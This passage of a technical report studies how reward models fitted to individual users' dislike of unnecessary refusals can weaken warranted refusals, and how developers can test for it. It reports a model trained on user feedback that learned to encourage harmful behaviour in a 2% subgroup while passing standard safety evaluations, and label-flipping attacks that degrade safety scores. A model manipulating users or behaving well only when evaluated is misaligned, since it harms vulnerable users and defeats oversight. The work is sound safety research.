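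A few ratings of harmful requests would correct this. Suppose the user with 100 benign pairs also rated three pairs about harmful requests and preferred the refusal in each. Under the blanket reading, each of those choices had a probability of 35%, so all three had a probability of about 4%. Under the conditional reading, the figures are 88% and 68%. The three pairs therefore favour the conditional reading by about 16 to 1. But a user may not have any such pairs. If 1% of a user's pairs concern harmful requests, the chance of having none is 74% with 30 pairs, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300.

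Refitting δ and γ to all 103 pairs gives δ ≈ −2.35 and γ ≈ 1.02. The margin on harmful requests rises from −0.62 to 0.67, and carry-over falls from 1 to 0.57. Three ratings are enough to make the margin positive again, although it remains well below the base model's 2. If 1% of pairs involve harmful requests, only about 8% of users with 100 pairs would have three or more such pairs.

The effect on behaviour can be abrupt. In the earlier example of a best-of-16 system built on a chatbot that refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, the margin is still positive after 30 benign ratings, and the system practically always shows a refusal. After 100 ratings the margin is negative, and the system shows a compliant answer 56% of the time. (This assumes that all refusals of a request earn one reward and all answers another. If rewards vary within each group, the change is more gradual.) Training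 the language model on the reward can reduce refusals further. By the earlier formula for the odds of refusing, a margin of −0.62 lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 91% when β = 1, and to about 4% when β = 0.1.

### How far the result depends on the inputs

All the inputs to this example are assumptions, and some strongly affect the result. The strength of the penalty, for example, is arbitrary. If the penalty is λδ²/2, the solution depends only on n/λ, so five ratings with λ = 0.1 have the same effect as 50 with λ = 1. In Pasch's Arena data, 100 ordinary pairs would contain about five ethical refusals. Five ratings against refusal with λ = 1 give a δ of about −0.74 and leave the margin on harmful requests at 1.26. With λ = 0.1, the margin falls to −0.12. In practice, the number of training passes and the learning rate often take the place of λ, and a developer may not know how strong a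 penalty they are equivalent to.

The example also assumes a user who never prefers a refusal. If the user prefers the refusal in four of the 100 benign pairs, about the rate at which ethical refusals beat normal answers in Pasch's data, δ is only −1.79 and the margin on harmful requests is 0.21. A few ratings in favour of unnecessary refusals thus reduce the penalty on warranted ones, because they limit the gap the model has to fit. A base model with a margin of 4 on harmful requests would keep a positive margin in every row of the table, but some of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested already scored full compliance highest on requests that look harmful.

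The 1% share of harmful requests is a guess about people who use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. Judging by the moderation tool's flags, the share is closer to 30% among the ethical refusals on Chatbot Arena, but few of the votes in those cases favoured the refusal.

The most important assumption is that the model represents all refusals alike, which makes carry-over 1. With a carry-over of 0.5, the margin on harmful requests would still be 0.69 after 100 pairs and 0.27 after 300.

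### Do reward models represent all refusals alike?

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, starting from Llama 3.2 language models with one and three billion parameters. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break each model's activations into 16,384 features, and identified those related to safety by comparing how strongly each feature activated on the preferred and rejected responses.

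One feature responds to refusals of illegal or unethical requests, and it comes with two contrasting examples. In the first, a user asks how to disguise an IP address and use a botnet to manipulate opinion polls before an election, and the annotators preferred the refusal. In the second, a user asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. One response refuses, saying this is illegal, but the annotators preferred the other, which explains the steps and mentions that the legal position is unclear. The first refusal is warranted and most people would call the second unnecessary, but the feature responds to both. A user's dislike of the GIF refusal could therefore lower the weight of a feature that also supports refusing to help manipulate polls.

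Other features have similarly mixed examples. In one example for a feature concerned with harmful content, the chatbot refuses to explain a backstabbing move in the video game *Dark Souls*. In another, for a feature about avoiding stereotypes, it refuses to help "poison the atmosphere" in a story, taking the request to be about harming living things. The researchers chose which examples to print, so these do not show how often such mixtures occur.

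To test whether a feature of this kind affects the reward, Shi and colleagues also multiplied the activation of another refusal-related feature by five. This raised the reward of the preferred response by an average of 1.04 across 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 across 20 pairs from general conversation. They conclude that the feature is specific to safety. But general conversation rarely contains refusals, so the test does not show whether the feature also responds to unnecessary ones. Testing it on refusals of harmless requests would have settled this.

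Reward models can nonetheless learn to treat the two kinds of refusal differently. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, pairs a refusal with an answer for requests that a chatbot should refuse and for harmless requests that contain alarming words. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored the refusal higher on 100% of the requests it should refuse and the answer higher on 87% of the harmless ones. For UltraRM-13b, the figures were 66% and 95%, and on a separate set of dangerous requests it scored the refusal higher only 18% of the time. The paper attributes scores like UltraRM's to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite bias, scoring the refusal higher on 81% of the requests it should refuse and the answer higher on only 42% of the harmless ones. These models are old, but they show that a reward model can learn from suitable data to score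 refusals according to whether the request is harmful. Zheng and colleagues also found that most of the reward models they tested switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusal when a malicious motive was added to a harmless-sounding request.

Even if the base model already makes this distinction, fitting it to a user's ratings can lower its reward for warranted refusals. Its margins can have opposite signs on the two kinds of request while a shared refusal feature contributes to both. A penalty on that feature would lower both margins, as in the worked example, where the base model started with the right signs.

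### Refusal directions inside language models

There is more evidence from language models than from reward models. It is relevant because developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a score, and the reward model probably inherits many of the language model's features.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared warranted and unnecessary refusals in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The unnecessary refusals were of harmless tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas at home into French. To find a direction for warranted refusals, they averaged the model's internal activations over refused harmful requests and subtracted the average over answered benign ones. They found a direction for unnecessary refusals the same way, using refused benign requests instead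 of harmful ones. At layer 17 the cosine between the two directions was 0.41. The real overlap may be smaller, because subtracting the same average from both can make the directions more similar.

The researchers then removed the direction for warranted refusals from the activations, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. Unnecessary refusals fell by less, so a developer who used this method to reduce over-refusal would lose more of the warranted refusals than of the unnecessary ones. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the direction was derived from warranted refusals. Carry-over is the reverse case, where a change aimed at unnecessary refusals affects warranted ones. Maskey and colleagues came closer to testing this when they adjusted each task separately, which eliminated the unnecessary refusals and affected the warranted ones less than the general method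 did.

The overlap also depends on the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including those based on safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. Most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost unrelated. Refusals based on safety and content policy resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. But steering the model along each of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusing more and over-refusing more. Directions that look separate can therefore have much the same effect on behaviour, so a cosine below 1 does not guarantee a small carry-over.

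*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses matched sets of requests to compare refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, and finds that they share a dominant direction. What the researchers learned from safety refusals transferred to knowledge refusals more readily than the reverse. A user who marks down replies such as "I don't have access to live data" might therefore also lower the reward for warranted refusals, but the asymmetry suggests that marking down unnecessary safety refusals would have a stronger effect.

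Suppose a reward model's own feature differences had a cosine of 0.41 and equal lengths. Carry-over would then be 0.41, and in the worked example the margin on harmful requests would fall from 2 to 0.93 after 100 benign pairs and to 0.59 after 300. With a base margin of 1, it would fall to −0.07 after 100 pairs. These figures are only illustrative, because the measured cosine describes how a language model represents a request before it responds, while a reward model compares two finished responses.

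### Harmfulness as a separate signal

The conditional reading is possible only if the model has an internal signal for H(x) that differs from its signal for refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the model starts to respond.

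Researchers computed the average activations for harmful requests that the models refused and for harmless requests that they answered, then checked which average the models' mistakes resembled. At the last word of the request, harmless requests that a model went on to refuse resembled other harmless requests, but at a later point, after the request, they resembled refused ones. Harmful requests that a model answered resembled other harmful requests at the last word and answered ones at the later point. The earlier activations thus mostly reflect harmfulness, and the later ones mostly reflect refusal. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

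The researchers also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", although the same steering makes the model refuse when the question is absent. The refusal direction therefore seems to control whether the model refuses, with little effect on whether it judges a request harmful.

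A reward model that inherits such a signal has enough information to represent γ, but the signal is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request as harmful or harmless depending on which group's average it resembles more. On harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, it was right 100% of the time for Llama 2, 79% for Llama 3 and 92% for Qwen2. On harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered, it was right 94%, 59% and 55% of the time. These requests are hard cases because they were selected for the models' mistakes, but they are also where a reward model's accuracy matters most.

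Training also may not use the harmfulness signal, even when the model has it. Ratings of benign requests give γ no gradient, however clearly the model represents harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues report something similar for language models. After they fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data, while its internal harmfulness signal stayed almost the same. Their training data differs from a user's ratings of benign requests, which include no examples of harmful compliance. But the result shows that a model can stop refusing dangerous requests while it still internally separates them from harmless ones.

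### Two other causes of the same loss

A lower reward for warranted refusals can have causes other than carry-over. The user may want help with harmful requests, or the fitting may have damaged the base reward model in a way unrelated to refusals. The causes affect different parts of the formula.

| Cause | Ratings that produce it | What changes | Effect of more ratings of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
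| Carry-over | Rejected refusals of benign requests | δ falls while γ stays near zero | Raises γ, if the user prefers refusal there |
| The user wants harmful help | Rejected refusals of harmful requests | δ + γ falls | Lowers the margin further |
| General loss of safety | Any, including pairs without a refusal | r₀ itself | Uncertain |

When a user wants harmful help, a low score for a warranted refusal accurately predicts that user's preference. If the user in the worked example had rejected the refusal in all three harmful pairs, the evidence would favour the blanket reading by about 160 to 1, and more ratings would only strengthen it. Such users may not be rare. Zheng and colleagues call it concerning that their participants preferred full compliance even when playing a malicious role, although role-play with screened responses is weak evidence of how many people would reward truly dangerous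 help.

A small number of such ratings can matter. Shi and colleagues reversed the labels on 0.5% of their training pairs (about 500), choosing the ones that most strongly reinforced safety. The smaller reward model's score on RewardBench's safety tests fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary conversation barely changed. With 5% reversed, the safety score fell to 71.8 and the conversation score was slightly higher than before. Reversing a random 5% left the safety score intact but lowered the conversation score from 89.4 to 84.1. The damage thus depends much more on which labels change than on how many. The experiment imitates a deliberate attack on a large dataset. One user's ratings would act through far fewer pairs, but without a majority of other ratings to offset them.

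A general loss of safety comes from changing the base model's weights. Even if the user rates only recipes and travel plans, the scores for refusals could shift, because the same weights serve many purposes. Dong and colleagues call this kind of side effect a personalisation tax and look for it in reasoning, general conversation and safety. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite an extreme case from other researchers, in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code then generated claims that humans should be enslaved. If reasoning declines along with safety, a penalty on refusals is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would not change the scores for mathematical answers.

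Which causes can occur depends on how the developer personalises the reward. Freezing the base rewards, as Barreto and colleagues do, prevents damage to them, but carry-over remains possible because a single weight may apply to both warranted and unnecessary refusals. Updating every weight, as Dong and colleagues do, allows all three causes, and more than one can be present in the same user's ratings. For example, someone who mostly marks down unnecessary refusals may also have voted for a lurid story that the chatbot was right to decline.

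## Testing a user's reward model for the error, and how often it has been found

A developer can test whether a reward model has learned to penalise warranted refusals by comparing how it scores refusals before and after it adapts to the user. The test uses fixed responses to requests the user never rated, and the developer also checks what the chatbot then writes.

### Scoring matched requests

The tester starts by writing pairs of requests, one benign and one harmful, that are similar in topic, wording and length. A request for a text in which a bank warns its customers about card fraud can be paired with the earlier request for a text that poses as a bank to get a pensioner's card number. If the pairs were not matched, and all the harmful requests concerned weapons and all the benign ones software, a difference between the two groups might only mean that the reward model had changed how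 it scores answers about software. The benign requests should sound alarming, because chatbots tend to refuse such requests needlessly.

Some requests fit neither group. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on training a chatbot to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals, sorts test requests into benign, malicious and dual-use. The user's intent is unclear in dual-use requests, so people will disagree about whether a refusal is warranted. The tester should leave these requests out of the carry-over calculation but still score them, since their margins probably start near zero and change sign easily.

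For each request, the tester writes one answer and three refusals: a flat one, one that gives a reason and one that points to something safe. The tester should average the scores of the refusals, because the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested had strong and conflicting preferences about how to refuse. The tester uses the same texts before and after adaptation so that any change in the margin comes from the reward model. The answer to a harmful request has to read as compliance, but it need not contain working details. However, a vague answer may score lower than a full one, which would make the margin look safer than it is.

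The tester then computes carry-over by dividing the average change in the harmful margin by the average change in the benign margin. If the benign margin falls from −1 to −3 and the harmful margin falls from 2 to 1.2, carry-over is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. The damage depends on where the harmful margin started, because the same fall from 0.5 would end at −0.3. The tester should therefore also report the share of harmful requests on which the margin changed sign.

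Accuracy on a safety benchmark is a poor substitute for this calculation because it measures only whether the refusal scores higher than the answer. In the worked example, 30 benign ratings lowered the refusal's margin over the answer on harmful requests from 2 to 0.23. If the margin fell by this much on every harmful request, accuracy would stay at 100%, but the model's estimated probability that the user prefers the refusal would fall from 88% to 56%.

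The ratio can mislead in two ways. If the user's ratings barely moved the benign margin, the tester divides by a number close to zero and gets a huge or meaningless result, so it is better to report both changes alongside the ratio. Adaptation can also shrink or stretch all of a model's scores. If every score halves, a harmful margin of 2 becomes 1 and a benign margin of −1 becomes −0.5. This looks like a loss of safety and gives a carry-over of −2, although the model ranks every pair as before. To detect this, the tester can include ordinary comparisons between a good and a bad answer and check whether their score gaps changed by the same factor.

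To help separate carry-over from general damage to the base reward model, the tester fits a second copy of the model to the same user's ratings, leaving out every pair that contains a refusal. If the harmful margin falls as far in the copy as in the full model, the user's dislike of refusals did not cause the fall.

### From scores to generated answers

A reward model's scores can be only weakly linked to what the chatbot writes. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) fitted per-user reward models with several published methods and used them for guided decoding, which in their version adds a multiple of the reward to the language model's score for each candidate word. For each method, they measured how often the user's preferred response ranked higher under the reward model alone and under the combined score.

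The two measures hardly agreed on which methods were better. On Reddit summaries, Kendall's τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means that two rankings match and around 0 means that they are unrelated. One method ranked 77% of the pairs correctly on its own but only 50% to 55% when combined with the language model, which ranked 62% to 65% correctly without any reward. Another method fell only from 83% to 81% when combined with the language model. In a test of writing titles in the style of individual researchers, methods that differed by 20 points in ranking accuracy produced titles of almost the same quality.

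None of these tasks involved a refusal, and Rezk and colleagues did not test best-of-n sampling, which they consider too slow for personal use. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a closer link between accuracy and results in use, based on 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Both answers in each pair are good, but only one meets the needs of the person who asked. Accuracy on these pairs predicted the results of best-of-n sampling and policy training better than accuracy on earlier personal benchmarks did. Since both answers in a pair were rated highly for helpfulness and harmlessness, the benchmark cannot show whether a model penalises refusals.

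For refusals, the link is probably tighter under best-of-n than under guided decoding, because best-of-n depends almost entirely on the sign of the margin. The tester should therefore generate responses with whatever method the product uses. The language model is worth testing alone, with the base reward model, and with the per-user reward model. The second test shows whether the base reward model was already weakening refusals before personalisation.

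The responses then have to be graded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes generating four responses to each request and giving each one a safety score and a helpfulness score. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale of refusal severity. A 1 is a direct answer, a 2 is a partial refusal that may offer a safe alternative, a 3 is a plain refusal, a 4 also cites policy, and a 5 refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user. A scale like this is more sensitive than a yes-or-no label, because a chatbot may slide from 3 to 2 on harmful requests before it fully answers any of them. But it measures only refusal, and a 2 can be harmless or dangerous depending on which details the chatbot gave, so a safety score is still necessary.

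A language model will usually do the grading. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, checked such a judge against three people on 150 responses from simulated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.79 and a held-out person 0.81. But the judge was lenient about advice on risky behaviour, rating its harm 2.5 out of 5 on average, while the people rated it 3.3. If the leniency is constant, it cancels out when comparing answers from before and after adaptation, but it would still make any absolute rate of harmful answers look too low.

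### How many requests and how many users

Chatbots refuse most clearly harmful requests, so the drops in refusal rate worth detecting are small in percentage points. A drop from 95% to 90% doubles the number of harmful requests the chatbot fails to refuse. A tester needs about 435 requests in each of two independent samples to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the same requests before and after adaptation requires far fewer, as long as most of the changes are in the same direction.

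| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Requests per group, independent samples | Requests, same set before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 93% | about 2,200 | about 390 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 | 155 |
| 95% to 85% | 141 | 77 |
| 95% to 80% | 76 | 50 |

The last column assumes that the adapted system never refuses a request that the original answered. If 7% of requests switch from refusal to answer and 2% switch from answer to refusal, the 155 becomes about 280.

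Writing more requests is more useful than sampling more responses to each one. If a chatbot's responses to one request have a correlation of 0.8 in whether they refuse, four of them give about as much information as 1.2 responses to different requests. The extra requests take only modest work because the same ones can be used for every user.

These figures concern one user's model, but a developer also wants to know how many users have a faulty one. If none of 60 users shows the error, the true share could still be as high as about 5%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 users. Testing many users also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about 1.5 out of 60 unaffected users will appear to have lost refusals by chance, so a developer should retest any model that fails, using new requests.

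Averaging over users hides rare failures. If 2% of users had a reward model that eliminated every warranted refusal, the average refusal rate would fall only from 95% to 93.1%, a drop that a test with 435 requests per group would probably miss.

### What the user's own held-out ratings add

A negative margin on harmful requests may be a learning error or a correct prediction that this user wants harmful help. To find out which, the tester can hold out some of the user's ratings from fitting and check the pairs where the model scores the harmful answer above the refusal. If the user preferred the refusal in those pairs, the model made a learning error. If the user preferred the harmful answer, the prediction was right, and the developer has to decide as a matter of policy whether to act on it.

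A few such pairs can show which model fits the user better. In the worked example, after 100 benign ratings, the adapted model gives a 35% chance that the user prefers a refusal of a harmful request, while the base model gives 88%. If the user chose the refusal in two held-out pairs, the evidence favours the base model by about 6 to 1, and if the user chose the answer in both, it favours the adapted model by about 30 to 1. A single choice could be a slip, since people do not always repeat their choices. Dong and colleagues think that this consistency probably does not exceed 0.9.

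The tester has to measure accuracy on the harmful pairs separately, because they have little effect on overall accuracy on held-out ratings. A model that is right on 99 benign pairs and wrong on one harmful pair scores 99%.

Existing datasets make this check hard to carry out. Cai and colleagues kept the 1,287 people in PRISM who had at least six conversations and reserved half of each person's data for testing, which leaves about three conversations per person for the test. Their Reddit data has about 3,750 pairs from each of 40 annotators, but the annotators compared summaries, and a request to summarise a post rarely gives a chatbot anything to refuse. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) assembles pairs from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users, with at least five pairs each. These users would suit a direct test, but the dataset keeps only pairs on which five automatic judges disagreed strongly.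 Judges would often agree when comparing a warranted refusal with a dangerous answer, so the filter may have removed many of the most useful pairs.

A developer with live users can ask a few of them to rate responses to some harmful requests and withhold those ratings from the fitting. Waiting for such ratings to come in through normal use takes much longer: if 1% of ratings involve harmful requests, as assumed earlier, it takes about 300 ratings to collect three held-out pairs.

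### Individual reward models and the RewardBench safety score

Dong and colleagues come closest to testing per-user reward models for lost safety. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fitted copies of it to individual users, and ran RewardBench before and after the fitting. The shared models in the table learned from all users' pooled ratings. Scores are in percent.

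| Model | Ratings used | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | | 92 | 84 | 96 | 60 |
| Individual | TL;DR | 93 | 84 | 97 | 62 |
| Individual | Personal-LLM | 88 | 83 | 94 | 55 |
| Individual | P-SOUPS | 82 | 77 | 76 | 58 |
| Shared | TL;DR | 87 | 83 | 95 | 58 |
| Shared | Personal-LLM | 83 | 75 | 91 | 47 |
| Shared | P-SOUPS | 70 | 58 | 65 | 49 |

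In these scores, the individual models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, both on P-SOUPS. These losses are smaller than the paper's figure of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. Only the individual models' ordinary chat score fell by 20 points. They lost nothing on TL;DR, a set of real people's choices between summaries. The shared models, which were not personalised, had the larger safety losses.

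Dislike of refusals probably doesn't explain most of these losses. On P-SOUPS, the individual models lost twice as many points on ordinary chat as on safety, and a penalty on refusals would hardly affect chat. The shared P-SOUPS model predicted users' choices no better than chance (49%), so it had learned no usable preference from the ratings, yet it still lost 22 points on safety. This suggests a general loss of what the base model had learned.

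The users' preferences also offered little to learn about refusals. The six simulated users of P-SOUPS differ in the expertise, informativeness and style they want, and the five annotators of TL;DR compared summaries. The eight users of Personal-LLM are existing reward models, which may well disagree about refusals, but the study does not report whether they do. Dong and colleagues also trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 pairs, far more than one person's chat history is likely to supply, so the losses may differ in size for a model fitted on 30 ratings.

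RewardBench's safety score combines comparisons where refusing is right with comparisons where answering is right. It covers 740 comparisons in five subsets. Refusing is right in four of them: 100 dangerous requests, 100 offensive ones, 136 from a collection called Do-Not-Answer, and 154 from XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. The fifth has 250 harmless XSTest requests that contain alarming words and should be answered. A reward model that has learned to penalize all refusals will lose points on the first 490 comparisons and gain points on the other 250.

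These effects partly cancel. Suppose a model starts at 92% on both groups, then loses 10 points where it should prefer the refusal and gains 8 where it should prefer the answer. If every comparison counts equally, its safety score falls by only about 4 points, the same drop as the individual Personal-LLM models had. A model that lost 4 points on every subset would score the same. Looking for carry-over with RewardBench therefore requires reporting the two groups separately, which Dong and colleagues did not do.

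### Rewards that predict user satisfaction

Researchers found a conflict between pleasing people and refusing them before anyone fitted reward models to individual users. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Preference models (their name for reward models) trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did badly on the harmlessness ones, but models trained on both kinds together could handle both. One person's ratings of responses to everyday requests resemble the helpfulness data, in which a refusal is rarely the better response.

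Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on thumbs up and down from simulated users. The model already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. In one setting, a therapy-like chat, some users wanted approval for harmful behaviour and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage these users' harmful behaviour.

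It did so even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, and it continued to treat the rest appropriately. The background notes in each conversation were enough for the model to tell the groups apart. A per-user reward model would make this easier, since it is meant to reward different behaviour for different people. A test of 60 users would include no one from a 2% group about 30% of the time.

Standard evaluations did not reliably reveal the change. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the models often looked no worse than before. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety evaluations. A developer who checks a personalised model only on a public benchmark could therefore approve one that misbehaves with particular users.

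An April 2026 study by Eshuijs and colleagues builds on this work by examining what the reward itself favours. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using another language model to predict how satisfied a simulated user would be with each response. In the three settings, the chatbot acted as a life coach, advised on a risky behaviour the user had not tried before, or answered political questions. They then used a regression on 15,636 responses to users who wanted encouragement or agreement to relate predicted satisfaction to a harm score and features of the wording.

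Cautious phrases and plain refusals lowered the reward in all three settings. Caution had the largest effect of any wording feature in the life-coach and advice settings, and in the life-coach setting its effect was also larger than that of the harm score. In the political setting, refusals lowered the reward more than any other wording feature. Referring the user to a professional lowered the reward in the two advice settings.

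The users in this evidence were simulated, and the researchers told the predicting model that they wanted to hear "yes". One instruction described a user who wants to drink and is looking for a reason. Some dislike of caution therefore follows from the set-up. The measure of caution is also rough, since it counts phrases as ordinary as "such as" and "may be". In the life-coach setting, the harm score and the wording together explain only 24% of the variation in reward. Users in the two advice settings were asking about harmful behaviour, so a penalty on caution there reflects a wish for harmful encouragement, not carry-over from a dislike of unnecessary refusals.

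Lower rewards for caution did not always produce worse behaviour. In the life-coach setting, larger models mostly raised their reward by harmless means, such as asking the user questions, and they encouraged harm less than smaller models did. In the other two settings, larger models exploited the reward more. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the chatbot in the advice setting a therapist's role, explicit notes on the user's vulnerability and messages in a uniform style, the pattern came close to that in the life-coach setting. Most of the safety benchmarks they tried did not predict which models would become harmful. Because the results depended heavily on the setting, a tester should generate responses under the same system instructions and user information as the product.

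### Evidence from real users

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement for real users. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that fitted reward models to individual people's ratings and compared the refusal margins on harmful requests before and after fitting. The closest evidence comes from reward models that learn from the pooled reactions of many real users.

*WildReward* contains the most informative experiment. Among about 186,000 training examples, the researchers found and corrected 572 (0.3%) in which a user had objected to a justified refusal. They then trained a second model without the corrections and compared the two on RM-Bench, a benchmark with separate scores for harmful requests, where the model should prefer the refusal, and normal requests, where it should prefer the answer.

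Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on the harmful requests and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on the normal ones, as expected of a model that penalizes refusals in general. Scores for chat, mathematics and code changed by about one point, so an ordinary test of quality would not have revealed this pattern. The number of labels involved is close to the roughly 500 that Shi and colleagues reversed.

However, the 572 cases are objections to warranted refusals, so the experiment measures the effect of ratings that favor harmful help and does not isolate carry-over. The corrected model presumably still learned from users' complaints about unnecessary refusals, yet it scored the refusal higher on 90.4% of the harmful requests, which is some evidence against a large carry-over. Pooling ratings across users also matters, because a single user may supply no justified refusals to correct. Still, the result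 suggests that a few ratings in either direction can determine how a reward model treats warranted refusals.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, saw the same bias at Meta. They trained a reward model on a million responses from the company's chatbot to predict whether a user would add a heart emoji. The model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. A refusal without a heart counted as a negative example even if the user never complained. The researchers tried to remove such cases with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They do not say how often the penalty occurred, but they found that the heart reward and their safety reward generally conflicted.

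Personal information can also weaken refusals without any reward model. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots truthful, harmless memories of simulated users and sent them the same harmful requests with and without the memories. Across five language models and five memory systems, the memories raised the rate of harmful answers by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%. The increase was largest when the memories and the request were on the same topic. The researchers attribute this to the model inferring an innocent purpose for the request. A tester who compares a personalised chatbot with a plain one could mistake this effect for a faulty reward model, so both versions should have the same memories.

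## Feedback that says why a refusal was disliked

A developer who finds that a user's reward model penalises warranted refusals can ask the user for richer feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a choice between two responses, such as a reason, a comment, a correction, or a rating on a deliberately chosen contrasting request. The value of this feedback depends on which part of the reward it determines. In the earlier formula, δ is the user's adjustment for refusals in general and γ is the further adjustment when the request is harmful. Ratings of responses to benign requests determine δ but not γ.

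Those ratings also don't separate dislike of the refusal from dislike of its wording. Let ω be a separate adjustment for refusals that are curt and give no reason. If every refusal the user rejected was curt, the ratings determine only the sum δ + ω. In the worked example with 100 benign pairs, a penalty on the size of the adjustments would split the dislike evenly, at about −1.57 each. A courteous refusal of a harmful request would then keep a margin of 0.43, while a curt one would have a margin of −1.14. The even split comes from the penalty and may not match the user's preferences.

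The kinds of feedback below run from the cheapest for the user to the most laborious.

### Reasons to tick

Many assistants show a list of reasons after a thumbs down. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, part of Amazon's guidelines for web interfaces, describes the usual pattern: checkboxes if users may pick several reasons, a single-choice list if they may pick one, and an optional text field. Checkboxes suit refusals better because a user can object to both the refusal and its tone.

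According to *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses* from HighLevel, a marketing software company, users of its assistant can choose "Refused when it should have helped" or "Used the wrong tone", among other reasons. Choosing the first is evidence about δ, and choosing the second is evidence about ω.

The help pages for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude do not mention a feedback option for objecting to a refusal. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives "Offensive / Unsafe" as its example of a reason. OpenAI tells people reporting a ChatGPT message to tap thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Both options are for responses that went too far, not for unwanted refusals. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* mentions only the thumbs-down button, though a third-party tutorial, Guideflow's *How to give negative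 feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, describes a dropdown of issue types and a text field that appear after clicking it. Any of these menus may include a refusal option that the help pages leave out.

ChatGPT's feedback menu was simpler in May 2023, when its checkboxes followed the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless" (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024, *Constraining Participation*). An unnecessary refusal would presumably have been marked unhelpful, as would any vague or off-topic answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 people, most of them under 35, about giving feedback to ChatGPT. They conclude that the interface encourages quick, frequent comments on performance and discourages discussion. This format is poorly suited to feedback on refusals, because whether a chatbot should have refused is partly a question about norms.

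OpenAI used responses that users had reported as non-factual, along with additional labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 hallucinate less than GPT-3.5. Complaints about refusals could be used the same way, but a reward model fitted to one user requires knowing who made each complaint. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. This protects privacy but makes that copy useless for fitting a model to one person.

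The question also has to be clear. When ChatGPT flagged a message as a possible breach of its usage policy, it asked users whether the flag was a mistake and let them answer with a thumbs up or down. In a forum thread, *I’m confused about the thumbs up/down in regards to the following message*, a user could not tell whether a thumbs down meant that the message broke the policy or that it was fine. Two users with the same opinion could therefore send opposite labels. Shi and colleagues' experiment showed that a few hundred reversed safety labels can do a lot of damage.

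A tick for "Refused when it should have helped" still does not determine γ. The wording suggests that the user accepts some refusals, but HighLevel wrote it, and a user who wants no refusals at all will tick the same box. One version of the reward has separate adjustments for refusing benign requests (a) and harmful ones (b). If the trainer takes the wording literally, a ticked rating changes only a. This assumes that carry-over is zero, and it works only if something other than the tick establishes that the request was harmless.

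### Choosing among ways of refusing

The chatbot can show the user several responses to the same request instead of asking for a reason: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, partial help and full help. These differ in wording and in how much help they give, so the user's preferences among them show whether the user dislikes how a refusal is worded or the refusal itself.

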